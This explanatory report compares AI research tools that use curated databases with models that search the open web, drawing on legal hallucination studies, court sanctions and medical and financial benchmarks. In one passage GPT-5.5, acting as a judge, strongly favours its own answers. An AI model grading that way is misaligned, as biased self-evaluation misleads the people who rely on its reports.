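Because of examples like these, some researchers want to stop treating invented cases as the main problem. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper from Canada, proposes checking each important claim against the authority offered for it, and checking whether that authority governs in the court, on the date and at the stage of proceedings in question. The Wilgarten and *Arturo D.* answers would both fail this test.

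### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI tool while the researchers were running the first version of the study, so the only Thomson Reuters tool in that version was Ask Practical Law AI. The company gave them access after they published. They tested the Westlaw tool in the last week of May 2024, and its result was worse than the Ask Practical Law AI result that the company had objected to.

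Both publishers disputed the findings. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer who writes about electronic evidence, collects their replies. Thomson Reuters said its internal testing had shown a lower rate of hallucination. According to a legal blog quoted in the commentary, neither company has published the data behind its objections. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the tests and restated its claim more modestly. It said "our promise is not perfection", but that all linked citations would be free of hallucination.

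There is more force in the objection that the questions were unusually hard. The researchers wrote them to be hard, and they say themselves that their figures do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. They only wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the problem, and a failure rate of 17% on difficult questions is enough to show that it had not. (A rate for ordinary questions would need a sample of what lawyers actually ask, which only the publishers have.)

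The tests' age is now their biggest limitation. They all date from March to May 2024, and Lexis+ AI was already changing during the testing. LexisNexis introduced Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal in August 2025, both with newer models. The researchers withheld half of their questions so that others could repeat the test fairly. Other teams have been slow to produce their own tests. *From Process to Evidence* (July 2026), a paper on how far lawyers can rely on AI, reviews a handful of evaluations, each of particular tools on a particular task, and notes that the products change faster than the studies appear.

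### A brief full of real cases

The problem arose again in a 2026 criminal appeal. John Farris had pleaded guilty in Kentucky, and the trial judge applied a sentencing increase for his leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed two briefs arguing against the increase. The appeal judges became suspicious because the first file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

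In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit found that a brief contained three nonexistent quotations. The brief attributed one to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines and the other two to earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. All three sources are real, but none contains the quoted words. The judges could find no other authority with similar wording, so a mix-up between sources did not explain the errors.

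The brief also misstated both rulings. It said the court in *Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, but the court had upheld the increase. In *Anthony* the court did throw out an increase, and the brief said this was because nobody had shown that the defendant directed anyone. He had admitted directing others, and the court ruled for him on a narrow point about counting that had no bearing on Farris.

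The quotations in the brief were fabricated, and the two holdings were misgrounded. Checking that the cited cases exist would not have caught either kind of error.

Howe told the court that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which Howe then worked on for six hours. His office had acquired the software in August 2025, and he had not used it this way for an appeal before. He admitted that the AI had produced the quotations and that he had not checked them properly. He had practiced for 40 years without being disciplined.

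The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and ordered a new lawyer and new briefs, which delayed Farris's appeal further. It also sent the opinion to its chief judge, to consider disciplinary proceedings, and to the Kentucky Bar Association. That the cases were real, the judges wrote, "does not absolve him". They said that lawyers need to know how a tool can go wrong even when it comes from "trusted legal technology providers", and cited *Hallucination-Free?* for the point. (The wider duties of lawyers who use AI are a matter for professional rules.)

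The case is limited evidence about CoCounsel. The account of how the errors arose comes from Howe, and the opinion contains no response from Thomson Reuters. The opinion also doesn't identify which documents CoCounsel retrieved, so the software may have misread the full text of *Washington* or never accessed it. Drafting a brief also differs from answering a question, because a request for arguments on one side may well push a model towards authorities that sound helpful.

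A single case also can't show how often this happens. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, more than half of them (1,264) from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. Demir's figures don't distinguish tools with closed databases from general chatbots, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) says that the incidents reported by the time it was written came largely from consumer chatbots. Still, *Farris* is not the only exception. Demir mentions a federal court that in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

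### Specialist tools against ChatGPT

An October 2025 report by Vals AI comes closest to a direct comparison of closed and open sources in law. It compared three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT, which searches the web by default. Law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss, supplied 200 questions with model answers, and a group of practising lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Vals collected the products' answers in July 2025.

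Lawyers and law librarians then scored the answers blind. Accuracy counted for half of the score, what Vals calls authoritativeness (citing relevant and valid sources) for 40%, and presentation for 10%. Overall the four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

The specialist tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80% on accuracy, but the specialist tools averaged 6 points higher on authority.

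This suggests that a closed database improved the citations more than the answers. Better citations are still useful, because lawyers have to cite authorities in their briefs and judges will look them up. ChatGPT outscored the specialist tools on authority in only one of the ten types of question, the one that needed the most recent guidance or information. Vals attributed this to ChatGPT's access to the live web. But the 200 questions average only 20 per type, so a few answers could change the result for any type.

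ChatGPT and Midpage each failed to find the documents they needed for eight questions. ChatGPT would often say that it could not find the judgment or statute and then answer from memory, which could earn partial points. For safety, a lawyer might reasonably prefer a tool that stopped there. Vals also told the products which body of law to search, such as federal case law, which removed one of the harder steps in legal retrieval.

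The specialist legal tools did worse on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one place. Across all participants, scores on these questions were 14 points lower on average, and only ChatGPT's did not drop. One question required a survey of all 50 states. Counsel Stack timed out, while Alexi summarised a secondary source instead of looking up each state's law. ChatGPT and the human lawyers got the substance right but cited only a handful of public sources.

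The companies that dominate legal research did not take part in Vals AI's legal research benchmark. Legal IT Insider, in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, noted that Thomson Reuters, vLex and Harvey had taken part in Vals' February 2025 report on other legal tasks, and that LexisNexis had entered that one and then withdrawn. Harvey had little to test, since it had only moved into legal research in June through a deal with LexisNexis. The three specialists that stayed in are young or small companies, and Vals describes proprietary databases as an advantage even when they consist mainly of public data. The results may therefore understate what decades of editors' notes add. At least one of the participants is a Vals customer.

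### Models with both kinds of source

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Vals, tested 13 models directly, without a legal company's product around them. The models could search the web, search and read court decisions in the CourtListener archive, open web pages and store what they found. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed the 413 questions, which took about four hours each.

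Each question had a list of points, about nine on average, that a correct answer had to contain. An answer passed only if it contained all of them and its citations checked out. One question asked whether a Virginia haulage company could stop paying the firm that leased it two refrigerated trailers, after both broke down and the manufacturer went bankrupt and stopped honouring the warranty. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all valid, but failed because it missed one of the 12 required points. Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and covered every point, but failed because it cited no authority. Grok 4.3 used only web search, never opened the court archive, and earned about three quarters of the marks.

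Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall result, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct. GPT-5.5 reached 40.0%, and the weakest model 12.6%. With partial credit, scores were between 68% and 86%, so a typical answer was mostly right but lacked something a lawyer would need. On average, the models missed at least one of the most heavily weighted points on 29.5% of the questions. Bad citations alone caused failure in only 4.3% of runs, where the answer met every other requirement but a link was invalid or did not lead to the authority claimed.

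The pass rate was 20.4% on questions that required a model to reconcile several or conflicting authorities, and 29.9% on the rest. Searching more did not help much. The best model made fewer than 30 tool calls per question and split its searches about equally between the web and the court archive, while Kimi K2.6 made 112 and passed 15.5% of the questions.

Without tools, the average model scored 22.5 points lower, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. Every model scored higher with tools than any model did without them.

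This is strong evidence for retrieval, but it doesn't show whether closed or open sources work better. The models had either both the web and the court archive or neither, and Drozdov and colleagues did not report runs with only one of them, which would have separated their effects. The 13 models date from February to June 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, so 42.9% is probably too low for the best model available now. An AI judge graded the answers, though it agreed with a panel of lawyers about as often as the lawyers agreed with one another.

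### Asking about all fifty states

Statutory surveys are a harder test of a closed database, because the tool has to be right about every state, including those where the answer is no. Both big publishers advertise their AI for this task. Westlaw promises to save lawyers "hours or even days", and LexisNexis says its AI does in minutes what used to take weeks.

Every year, lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws, and publish the results as some 200 pages of tables. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) turned the tables from the 2023 edition into a set of questions called LaborBench. One question, posed for each state, is whether a claimant can choose to have state income tax withheld from unemployment benefits.

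Afane and colleagues asked the survey tools in Westlaw and Lexis+ AI 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench. They also tested STARA, a research system that some of them had helped build.

| System | Questions answered correctly | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" cases found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best standard RAG system in the earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
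| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often. One group of questions asked whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from a person's unemployment benefits. The tool correctly answered that Alabama may. It gave the same answer for Alaska, which may not, and cited sections on recovering food stamp money and on child support. The tool gave 20 such misgrounded answers on this topic alone, many of them by applying a law about child support deductions to food stamps.

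Lexis+ AI had the opposite fault, missing more than two thirds of the laws it should have found, including Alabama's. When the researchers repeated 24 questions for three states at a time instead of all 50, half of the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to Westlaw. Its tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to shorten the background that the other systems received in full. But customers face the same limit.

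The answer key, which came from the Department of Labor's tables, contained errors. The researchers read the statutes in 181 cases where STARA's answer was "yes" and the tables' was "no", and STARA was right in 135 of them. The federal lawyers had missed, among other things, grounds on which states can let people keep benefits they received by mistake. Correcting the key raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%.

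Afane and colleagues did not do the same full check for the commercial tools, because Westlaw alone had 596 apparent false positives. In a sample of three topics, 5 of Westlaw's 47 disputed answers and 3 of Lexis's 8 proved correct, compared with 7 of STARA's 9. The published figures for the two publishers are therefore rough. A full correction would mark as correct some of their "yes" answers that were counted as wrong, but it would also mark some of their "no" answers as errors, which would hurt Lexis's results most.

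The team also had a conflict of interest, since it was comparing rivals with its own system. Daniel Ho of Stanford co-wrote both LaborBench papers and *Hallucination-Free?*, and Vals produced the other two large tests. Most of the independent evidence on legal research tools comes from these two groups.

All of the systems answer from collections of law and none relies on the open web, yet their accuracy ranges from 58% to 83% before any corrections. The difference must come from how the software uses its collection, or from gaps that the publishers don't disclose. The researchers could not tell which, because neither company reveals its statutory database or search method.

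STARA's method is public. It splits each state's code into provisions, records each one's place in the structure, and attaches the definitions, cross-references and parent sections that the provision depends on. A keyword filter removes clearly irrelevant provisions, and a language model then checks every remaining one against the question, so STARA doesn't rely on a search engine to rank the right passage near the top. STARA missed some provisions because the filter removed them when a state had used unusual wording. It also missed rules that exist only in regulations, which it did not search.

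It is also slow, taking about 3.3 hours to survey 50 states on a single question, or 50 minutes when four tasks run at once.

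## Do medical tools with curated sources answer better than models that search the web?

Limiting a search to good medical sources can improve the answers, but there is little evidence that it helps in everyday practice. In the best-controlled experiment, restricting the search to approved websites raised the share of correct answers by 8 to 18 percentage points, but the researchers had written the questions from guidelines that those websites published. Two large comparisons of finished products in 2026 disagreed on whether OpenEvidence beats general models. The general models could search the web in both comparisons, so neither shows how much the choice of sources contributes.

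### The same models with and without an allow-list

*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models* (Masanneck, 2025) tested three of Perplexity's AI search models and OpenEvidence on 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology (AAN) guidelines. Half the questions asked for facts, and half described a patient. A team of neurologists in Düsseldorf wrote the questions and ran the test in March 2025. Each Perplexity model answered every question four times with access to the whole web and four times restricted to the websites of the academy and its journals. Two neurologists graded the 3,640 answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which tool had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

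| Perplexity model | Correct, whole web | Correct, two AAN sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

OpenEvidence, searching its own index of medical literature, got 82.5%.

This is the cleanest comparison in medicine because the model and questions stay the same and only the corpus changes. The allow-list cut Sonar's wrong answers by about a third, from 11.7% of the total. Graders marked an answer "wrong" only if it missed the question, contained incorrect or very incomplete information, or might harm a patient. In the two stronger models, the share of wrong answers hardly changed, and nearly all the gain came from answers that went from "inaccurate" to "correct", so the allow-list mostly improved answers that were already roughly right.

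One member of the team also sorted every cited page into professional sources, such as journals and guidelines, and nonprofessional ones, such as news sites, blogs and general health portals. Sonar's odds of a better grade halved when it cited at least one nonprofessional page and roughly doubled when it cited the academy or its journals. Sonar-Pro also did better when it cited guidelines, but citing nonprofessional pages made no significant difference. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro's grades did not depend significantly on either kind of source.

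Masanneck suggests that weaker models benefit most from curated sources because they no longer have to separate good sources from bad ones. This is plausible, since a stronger model that finds a guideline next to a blog post can probably tell which to follow. But the analysis only shows a correlation between the sources in an answer and its grade. When a hard question has no clear guideline, a model could use a blog and also make a mistake that the blog didn't cause.

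If blogs weren't hurting the strongest model, excluding them probably doesn't explain why the allow-list raised its score by 8 points. Most likely, the list pointed the search to the right documents, since all 130 questions came from AAN guidelines and the two permitted sites publish those guidelines. A doctor with a real question does not know in advance which two websites hold the answer.

Masanneck acknowledges this but argues that it cannot fully explain the results, because the team had paraphrased part of the wording, no model came close to 100%, and OpenEvidence did about as well with a much broader collection. A fairer test would keep the questions and permit only European neurology guidelines. Masanneck recommends such a test, but the team has not yet reported one.

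The OpenEvidence result can also count against curation. OpenEvidence scored 82.5%, almost the same as the 80% and 81% that the two stronger Perplexity models scored when searching the whole web. A broad curated index gave no visible advantage over a decent model with open search, and only the source list that matched the exam gave a large one. The comparison is rough because OpenEvidence doesn't disclose its model. The Perplexity models are also old by now. Sonar and Sonar-Pro ran on Meta's Llama 3.3, and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro ran on DeepSeek-R1.

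### General models against OpenEvidence and UpToDate

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, compared the medical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models scored higher on all three tests. Two of the tests were samples of 500 items from the public benchmarks MedQA and HealthBench. MedQA consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. HealthBench, which OpenAI created, contains realistic health conversations and scores each answer against criteria that doctors wrote.

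Vishwanath and colleagues added the third test because a referee of the original manuscript complained that no doctor had graded anything, according to their *Peer Review File* (2026), which reproduces the referees' reports and the replies. The researchers collected 100 questions that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's private version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written each one. Three physicians graded each answer.

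Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52, followed by Google's AI Overview (the summary above Google's search results) at 3.27, OpenEvidence at 3.24 and UpToDate at 3.17. Every significant difference was between a system in the top three and one in the bottom three, and all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

The researchers report that the general models had web search turned on in all runs, though a model can still answer without using it. Google's AI Overview, which is also built on open web search, scored no better than the two clinical tools. The openness of the corpus therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between the top and bottom groups. Model quality is a more likely explanation.

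OpenEvidence's lowest mark was for clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. If the overall score is a plain average of the four marks, its other three averaged about 3.4, still below the leaders' overall scores but much closer to them. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions, against 1% to 3% for OpenEvidence and the general models. That surely lowered its score, although declining may be right for a tool that searches only its own articles. The physicians also flagged harmful content and hallucinations, and neither differed significantly between the six systems, but a test of 100 questions would have detected only a very large difference.

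The referees raised serious objections to the benchmarks. MedQA and HealthBench are public, and general models learn from web text, so they may have seen the questions and answers in training. The first version of the study used a single OpenAI model to grade answers to HealthBench, OpenAI's own benchmark, and another OpenAI model was among those tested. The researchers replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but these were the same three models they were testing. One referee still wanted the physicians' grades to be the main evidence and HealthBench only a supplement.

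Critics also objected to the format. The researchers reached the general models through developer interfaces but typed each question into the clinical tools' web pages, where hidden instructions and length limits could affect the answer. They replied that they had no better option because the clinical tools offered no public developer interface. One referee said that clinical tools are reference works for professionals, and that a benchmark of free-form conversation puts them at a disadvantage. Another asked whether the communication scores rewarded answers written for patients, who are not OpenEvidence's users, and pointed to NOHARM, a clinical safety benchmark on which a specialist model had narrowly beaten the best general one.

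The physicians' grades avoid the contamination problem because the 100 questions had not been published. But the grades are not very precise. The graders' agreement on individual answers was between 0.10 and 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of their disagreements were by a single point, but even that is large compared with the gap between the groups, which is about a third of a point. Each system's average rests on 300 gradings, so the ranking could still be right.

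Spichak (2026) collected reactions to the study in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. It alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann said that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its relevant interests under the journal's rules. UpToDate objected that the sample was too small and that outsiders could not reproduce the study, since the researchers had released the grading rubric and sample questions but not all 100 questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, found the results unsurprising and said that overall ratings favour general models because they are more fluent and conversational.

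### A second comparison with the opposite result

Within weeks, a preprint reported that doctors preferred OpenEvidence. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search enabled. The test set, Real-POCQi, contains 620 questions that US physicians had put to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026, lightly reworded to protect privacy. One question asks which infections are especially dangerous for people with hereditary spherocytosis, a blood disorder, and another asks whether semaglutide is linked to a particular eye disease.

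The 149 graders were practising physicians in 36 states, and each received questions from their own specialty. For each question, they saw two answers side by side, without the systems' names, and chose the better one on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, or called a tie. The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

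OpenEvidence had a win difference of +25 points on accuracy, while Claude and Gemini were close to zero and GPT-5.5 was at −21. Ties were common. Against GPT-5.5, OpenEvidence won 45% of the accuracy comparisons, lost 15% and tied the rest. It led on all five measures, including among physicians who had no OpenEvidence account, though by a slightly smaller margin in that group.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped to design the data collection, emailed the survey and paid the physicians who completed it. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. Feng, a biostatistician at the University of California, San Francisco, followed an analysis plan fixed in advance and did not know which system was which, and the team has published all the questions, answers and ratings. These safeguards do more to prevent bias in the analysis than in the sample. The survey went to 12,000 physicians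 and 149 (1.2%) completed it, and those who answer an email from OpenEvidence may not be typical.

The 39-point lead on source quality is odd because the main analysis used only graders who saw the answers without citations, so they had to judge the sources from whatever the text mentioned. In a smaller group that also saw the citations, the lead grew to 59 points on source quality and 36 on accuracy. The citations may have been better, but Feng and colleagues had made this a secondary analysis because citation style can reveal which product wrote an answer.

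Answer length may explain some of GPT-5.5's poor showing. Every system did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence still came out ahead on accuracy when its answer was the shorter one.

| | NYU Langone study | Feng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the real questions | Clinicians using the hospital's GPT | Physicians using OpenEvidence |
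| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physician graders | 12 | 149, matched by specialty |
| Method of grading | Each answer alone, 1 to 4 | Pairs of answers, side by side |
| Web search for general models | On | On |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Web page | The company's developer interface |
| Winner | General models | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the type of tool that did best was the one whose users had supplied the questions. Feng and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the conflicting results, because clinicians may ask a chatbot different questions than they ask a reference tool. It can't be the full explanation, because the two teams also got opposite results on HealthBench. The NYU team used a panel of AI models to score answers against checklists, and the general models scored higher. Feng's team had physicians compare pairs of answers to 187 HealthBench questions,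 and OpenEvidence had a win difference of +14 on accuracy.

The grading method is probably part of the reason. Feng and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude to repeat the physicians' comparisons. The AI judges usually agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but they ranked the other systems quite differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The three judges' combined rankings were almost unrelated to the physicians'. How the researchers accessed OpenEvidence may matter too. The NYU team copied answers from a web page and found them unclear, while Feng's team used the developer interface to avoid formatting problems and cut-off text.

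Both studies can help a hospital choose a product, but neither isolates the effect of curated sources, because OpenEvidence differs from GPT-5.5 in its model, instructions and search software as well as its library. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's advantage to engineering and customisation for one group of users, and gave the general models little special prompting.

### Changing only the documents

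A researcher can separate the effect of the corpus from that of the model by running one model on several collections. *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) did this with GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on three sets of questions. PubMedQA covers the findings of research papers, MedQA is the licensing-exam set, and DRKG covers known relations between drugs and diseases.

| What GPT-3.5 searched | PubMedQA | MedQA | DRKG |
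| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical corpus | 68.5% | 67.0% | 35.5% |
| World Wide Web | 60.2% | 66.3% | 33.8% |
| General corpus | 57.4% | 63.6% | 31.9% |
| Medical and general corpora combined | 68.7% | 67.3% | 35.4% |

The medical corpus scored about 8 points higher than the web on PubMedQA. This comparison has the same problem as the neurology one, because PubMedQA's questions come from PubMed abstracts and Li and Zhu built their medical corpus from PubMed. On exam questions the gap was 0.7 points, less than the variation between repeated runs. Adding the general material to the medical corpus did not make results worse.

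Without any documents, GPT-3.5 scored 36.7% on PubMedQA. Web search added about 23 points and switching to a medical corpus added 8 more, so most of the gain came from having any documents to consult.

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five freely downloadable models with four collections: 16 million PubMed abstracts, 18 medical textbooks, doctors' replies to patients on the site HealthCareMagic, and Yahoo Answers, where any member of the public could answer a question. Across ten sets of questions, results with the expert and lay collections were usually within two points of each other. On multiple-choice questions, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 averaged 86.5% with Yahoo Answers, 83.6% with textbooks and 86.4% with no documents.

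This does not show that Yahoo Answers is a safe medical reference. The models may have learned most of the answers in training, since the exam questions have been public for years, and a model that doesn't use its documents will do equally well with good and bad ones. For open-ended questions, Nourbakhsh and colleagues mainly measured how many words an answer shared with a reference answer. A wrong dose changes one word, so it barely affects the score. They also did not test the strongest commercial models.

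The study's most useful experiment for this question tested the effect of irrelevant documents, using 100 research questions for which the search had found the needed evidence. Llama's accuracy rose from 41% without documents to 66% with them, but fell to 26% when 20 unrelated documents were added. The smaller models and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also did worse with the unrelated documents than with no documents. Using a closed corpus doesn't prevent this if the corpus is large and the search is poor. The web is more cluttered than a journal collection, but 16 million abstracts still contain plenty of material irrelevant to any given question.

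A small collection of sources avoids the clutter. In *Demo*, DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how small it could be, using questions about long COVID, a condition with more than 200 reported symptoms and no settled treatment. They compared six versions of one chatbot. One had no documents, and the other five searched, respectively, a single guideline, the guideline plus three systematic reviews, the 110 papers the guideline cites, all of PubMed, and the web. A physician who specialises in long COVID wrote 20 questions, and GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs.

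The four-document collection beat the other collections overall, with win rates of 57.5% to 65%. That is 11.5 to 13 wins on 20 questions, counting a tie as half, so chance could explain a good part of its lead. The overall comparison excluded the web version because the web search did not supply the retrieved passages needed to judge whether an answer was faithful to its sources.

The answers to one question, about autonomic dysfunction, in which the body loses control of functions such as heart rate, are more informative than the win rates. The version that searched PubMed endorsed exercise training, based on a review that carried over treatments from other diseases. Long COVID specialists warn against this because standard exercise programmes can make the symptoms worse. The version with 110 papers recommended injections into a nerve cluster in the neck, which have little research behind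 them. The four-document version called for tailoring any activity to the patient, acknowledged the gaps in the evidence and suggested involving a specialist.

Every source behind the exercise advice was in a respectable index of medical literature, so a tool that searches only peer-reviewed journals could make the same mistake, as could a web search told to prefer them. Experts had already weighed the studies against each other, which helped here and is also the argument for a tool like UpToDate Expert AI. The difference would probably be smaller for a disease where the evidence is settled.

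### Real references and inaccurate summaries

One clear advantage of curated tools is that their references exist. In *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned for 150 standard prompts, about 33 per answer. They confirmed no fabricated references, though three citations had attribution errors. Most of the cited papers were recent and from influential journals.

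General chatbots have done much worse on similar checks. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared advice about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. Two reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's references, but could fully verify only 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33. They classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 as fabricated. Most of the rest were vague mentions of "guidelines". The reviewers counted any article they couldn't find as fabricated, which may be a little harsh.

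For *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders collected 2,736 references on orthopaedic recommendations. About 7% were fabricated, and only 49% were correct in every detail. The most common mistake was a wrong PubMed number, which is more likely when a model writes a reference from memory than when it copies one from an open page. A general model that searches the web and cites only the pages it opened should do much better. In the neurology experiment, Perplexity's open-web models showed no meaningful fabrication of sources.

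Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the references support OpenEvidence's answers. That question matters more, and the evidence on it is much sparser and less reassuring. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, also found no fabricated citations. It did find errors of interpretation despite accurate citations, and accuracy varied more on complex cases than on questions that a guideline answers directly.

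Paije Wilson and four colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment and found inaccuracies both in its answers and in its summaries of the cited sources. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a group of Wisconsin health librarians, points out that other researchers have largely overlooked inaccurate summaries. Stanford's tests of legal research tools found the same problem, with models misreporting genuine documents that the database had supplied.

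OpenEvidence added a feature called EvidenceGrade in July 2026, after both of the big product comparisons. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes it as a way to score and display the clinical certainty of the literature that an answer cites. These grades would help a doctor spot a weak study, but a strong trial would presumably still get a good grade even if the answer misdescribed it.

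Curated sources can also suit some countries better than others. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Taiwan and Uruguay, tried OpenEvidence on ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the searches completely or almost entirely accurate, though they were grading their own searches. Searches from the United States matched management guidelines better and seemed more valuable overall. A Kenyan doctor could therefore get a correct, well-sourced answer written for a hospital with different drugs and equipment.

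### Missed emergencies

The clearest documented errors by a named clinical tool and a consumer health assistant come from one test of triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence the same cases that other researchers had used on ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's assistant for the public. Clinicians had written 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms alone and one with objective clinical data added. Varying the patient's background and circumstances brought the total to 960 prompts.

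ChatGPT Health had rated 51.6% of the true emergencies as less urgent than they were. OpenEvidence did so in 12.5% of them, which is still a lot for a product that doctors consult at work. Both tools also recommended more care than necessary for most of the patients who could safely have stayed at home, 68.0% for OpenEvidence and 64.8% for ChatGPT Health. Remarks in the description that pushed towards a particular conclusion had swayed ChatGPT Health but did not sway OpenEvidence.

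The journals can't be credited with all of this, because the two products also differ in their models, instructions and intended readers, and the ChatGPT Health figures come from an earlier study. The results within OpenEvidence are more informative because its corpus was the same throughout. OpenEvidence missed 25% of the emergencies when given only symptoms, and none when the description included objective data. The errors came from a lack of information about the patient, so a better library would probably not have prevented them.

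OpenEvidence also declined to assign a level of urgency in 65 of the 960 responses, all for non-urgent cases described by symptoms alone. Jia and colleagues treat refusals as a separate outcome and argue that their consequences should be assessed separately too.

Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical education centre, doubts that anyone expects a reference work to do this. He uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

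## Do financial AI agents need licensed data, or is the open web enough?

A licensed database helps a lot with looking up a single figure. In a large test that ran the same models both ways, the best ones were right about 90% of the time with a database and between 20% and 71% of the time with web search alone. But one company supplied both the database and the answer key, and the models date from late 2025. The best newer models, which can read whole web pages, score 70% to 77% on hard financial questions without licensed data. Many of the remaining mistakes involve the wrong period, unit or definition, which a licensed database does not prevent.

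Many finance questions have one exact number as their answer. For example, Stryker, a US medical device maker, reported $472 million for the amortisation of intangible assets within its operating expenses in fiscal 2020. A tool looking for this figure has to match the company, year, unit and accounting line, because a real number from the next column would still be a wrong answer.

The figure is also public, because listed companies publish their accounts. Data companies therefore sell their work on the figures rather than access to them. Daloopa, for example, extracts figures from the filings, earnings releases and investor presentations of more than 4,000 companies. Its analysts label the figures and link them to the source documents. An AI tool could read those documents itself, so the question is how much this work improves its answers.

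### The same models with and without a database

In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked AI agents 500 questions, each with one number as its answer, such as a balance sheet item or a sales forecast. Nearly half concerned companies outside the US. In some runs the model had only its maker's web search tool. In others it also had a connector to Daloopa's database that could find a company, list its available figures and fetch one for a given period.

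Each model ran with and without extended reasoning, in which it works through a problem at length before answering. Gemini's reasoning can't be turned off, so it ran at a low setting instead. There were 14 configurations in total because the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran only with the database.

| What the model could use | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
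| Web search | 64.0% | 51.2% | 23.0% | – |
| Web search, with reasoning | 69.2% | 70.8% | 19.8% | – |
| Web search and database | 86.6% | 80.2% | 88.0% | 81.8% |
| Web search and database, with reasoning | 90.6% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 86.0% |

With reasoning on, the database added 18 points for GPT-5.2, 21 for Gemini and 71 for Claude Opus. With the database, the three models scored within two points of each other.

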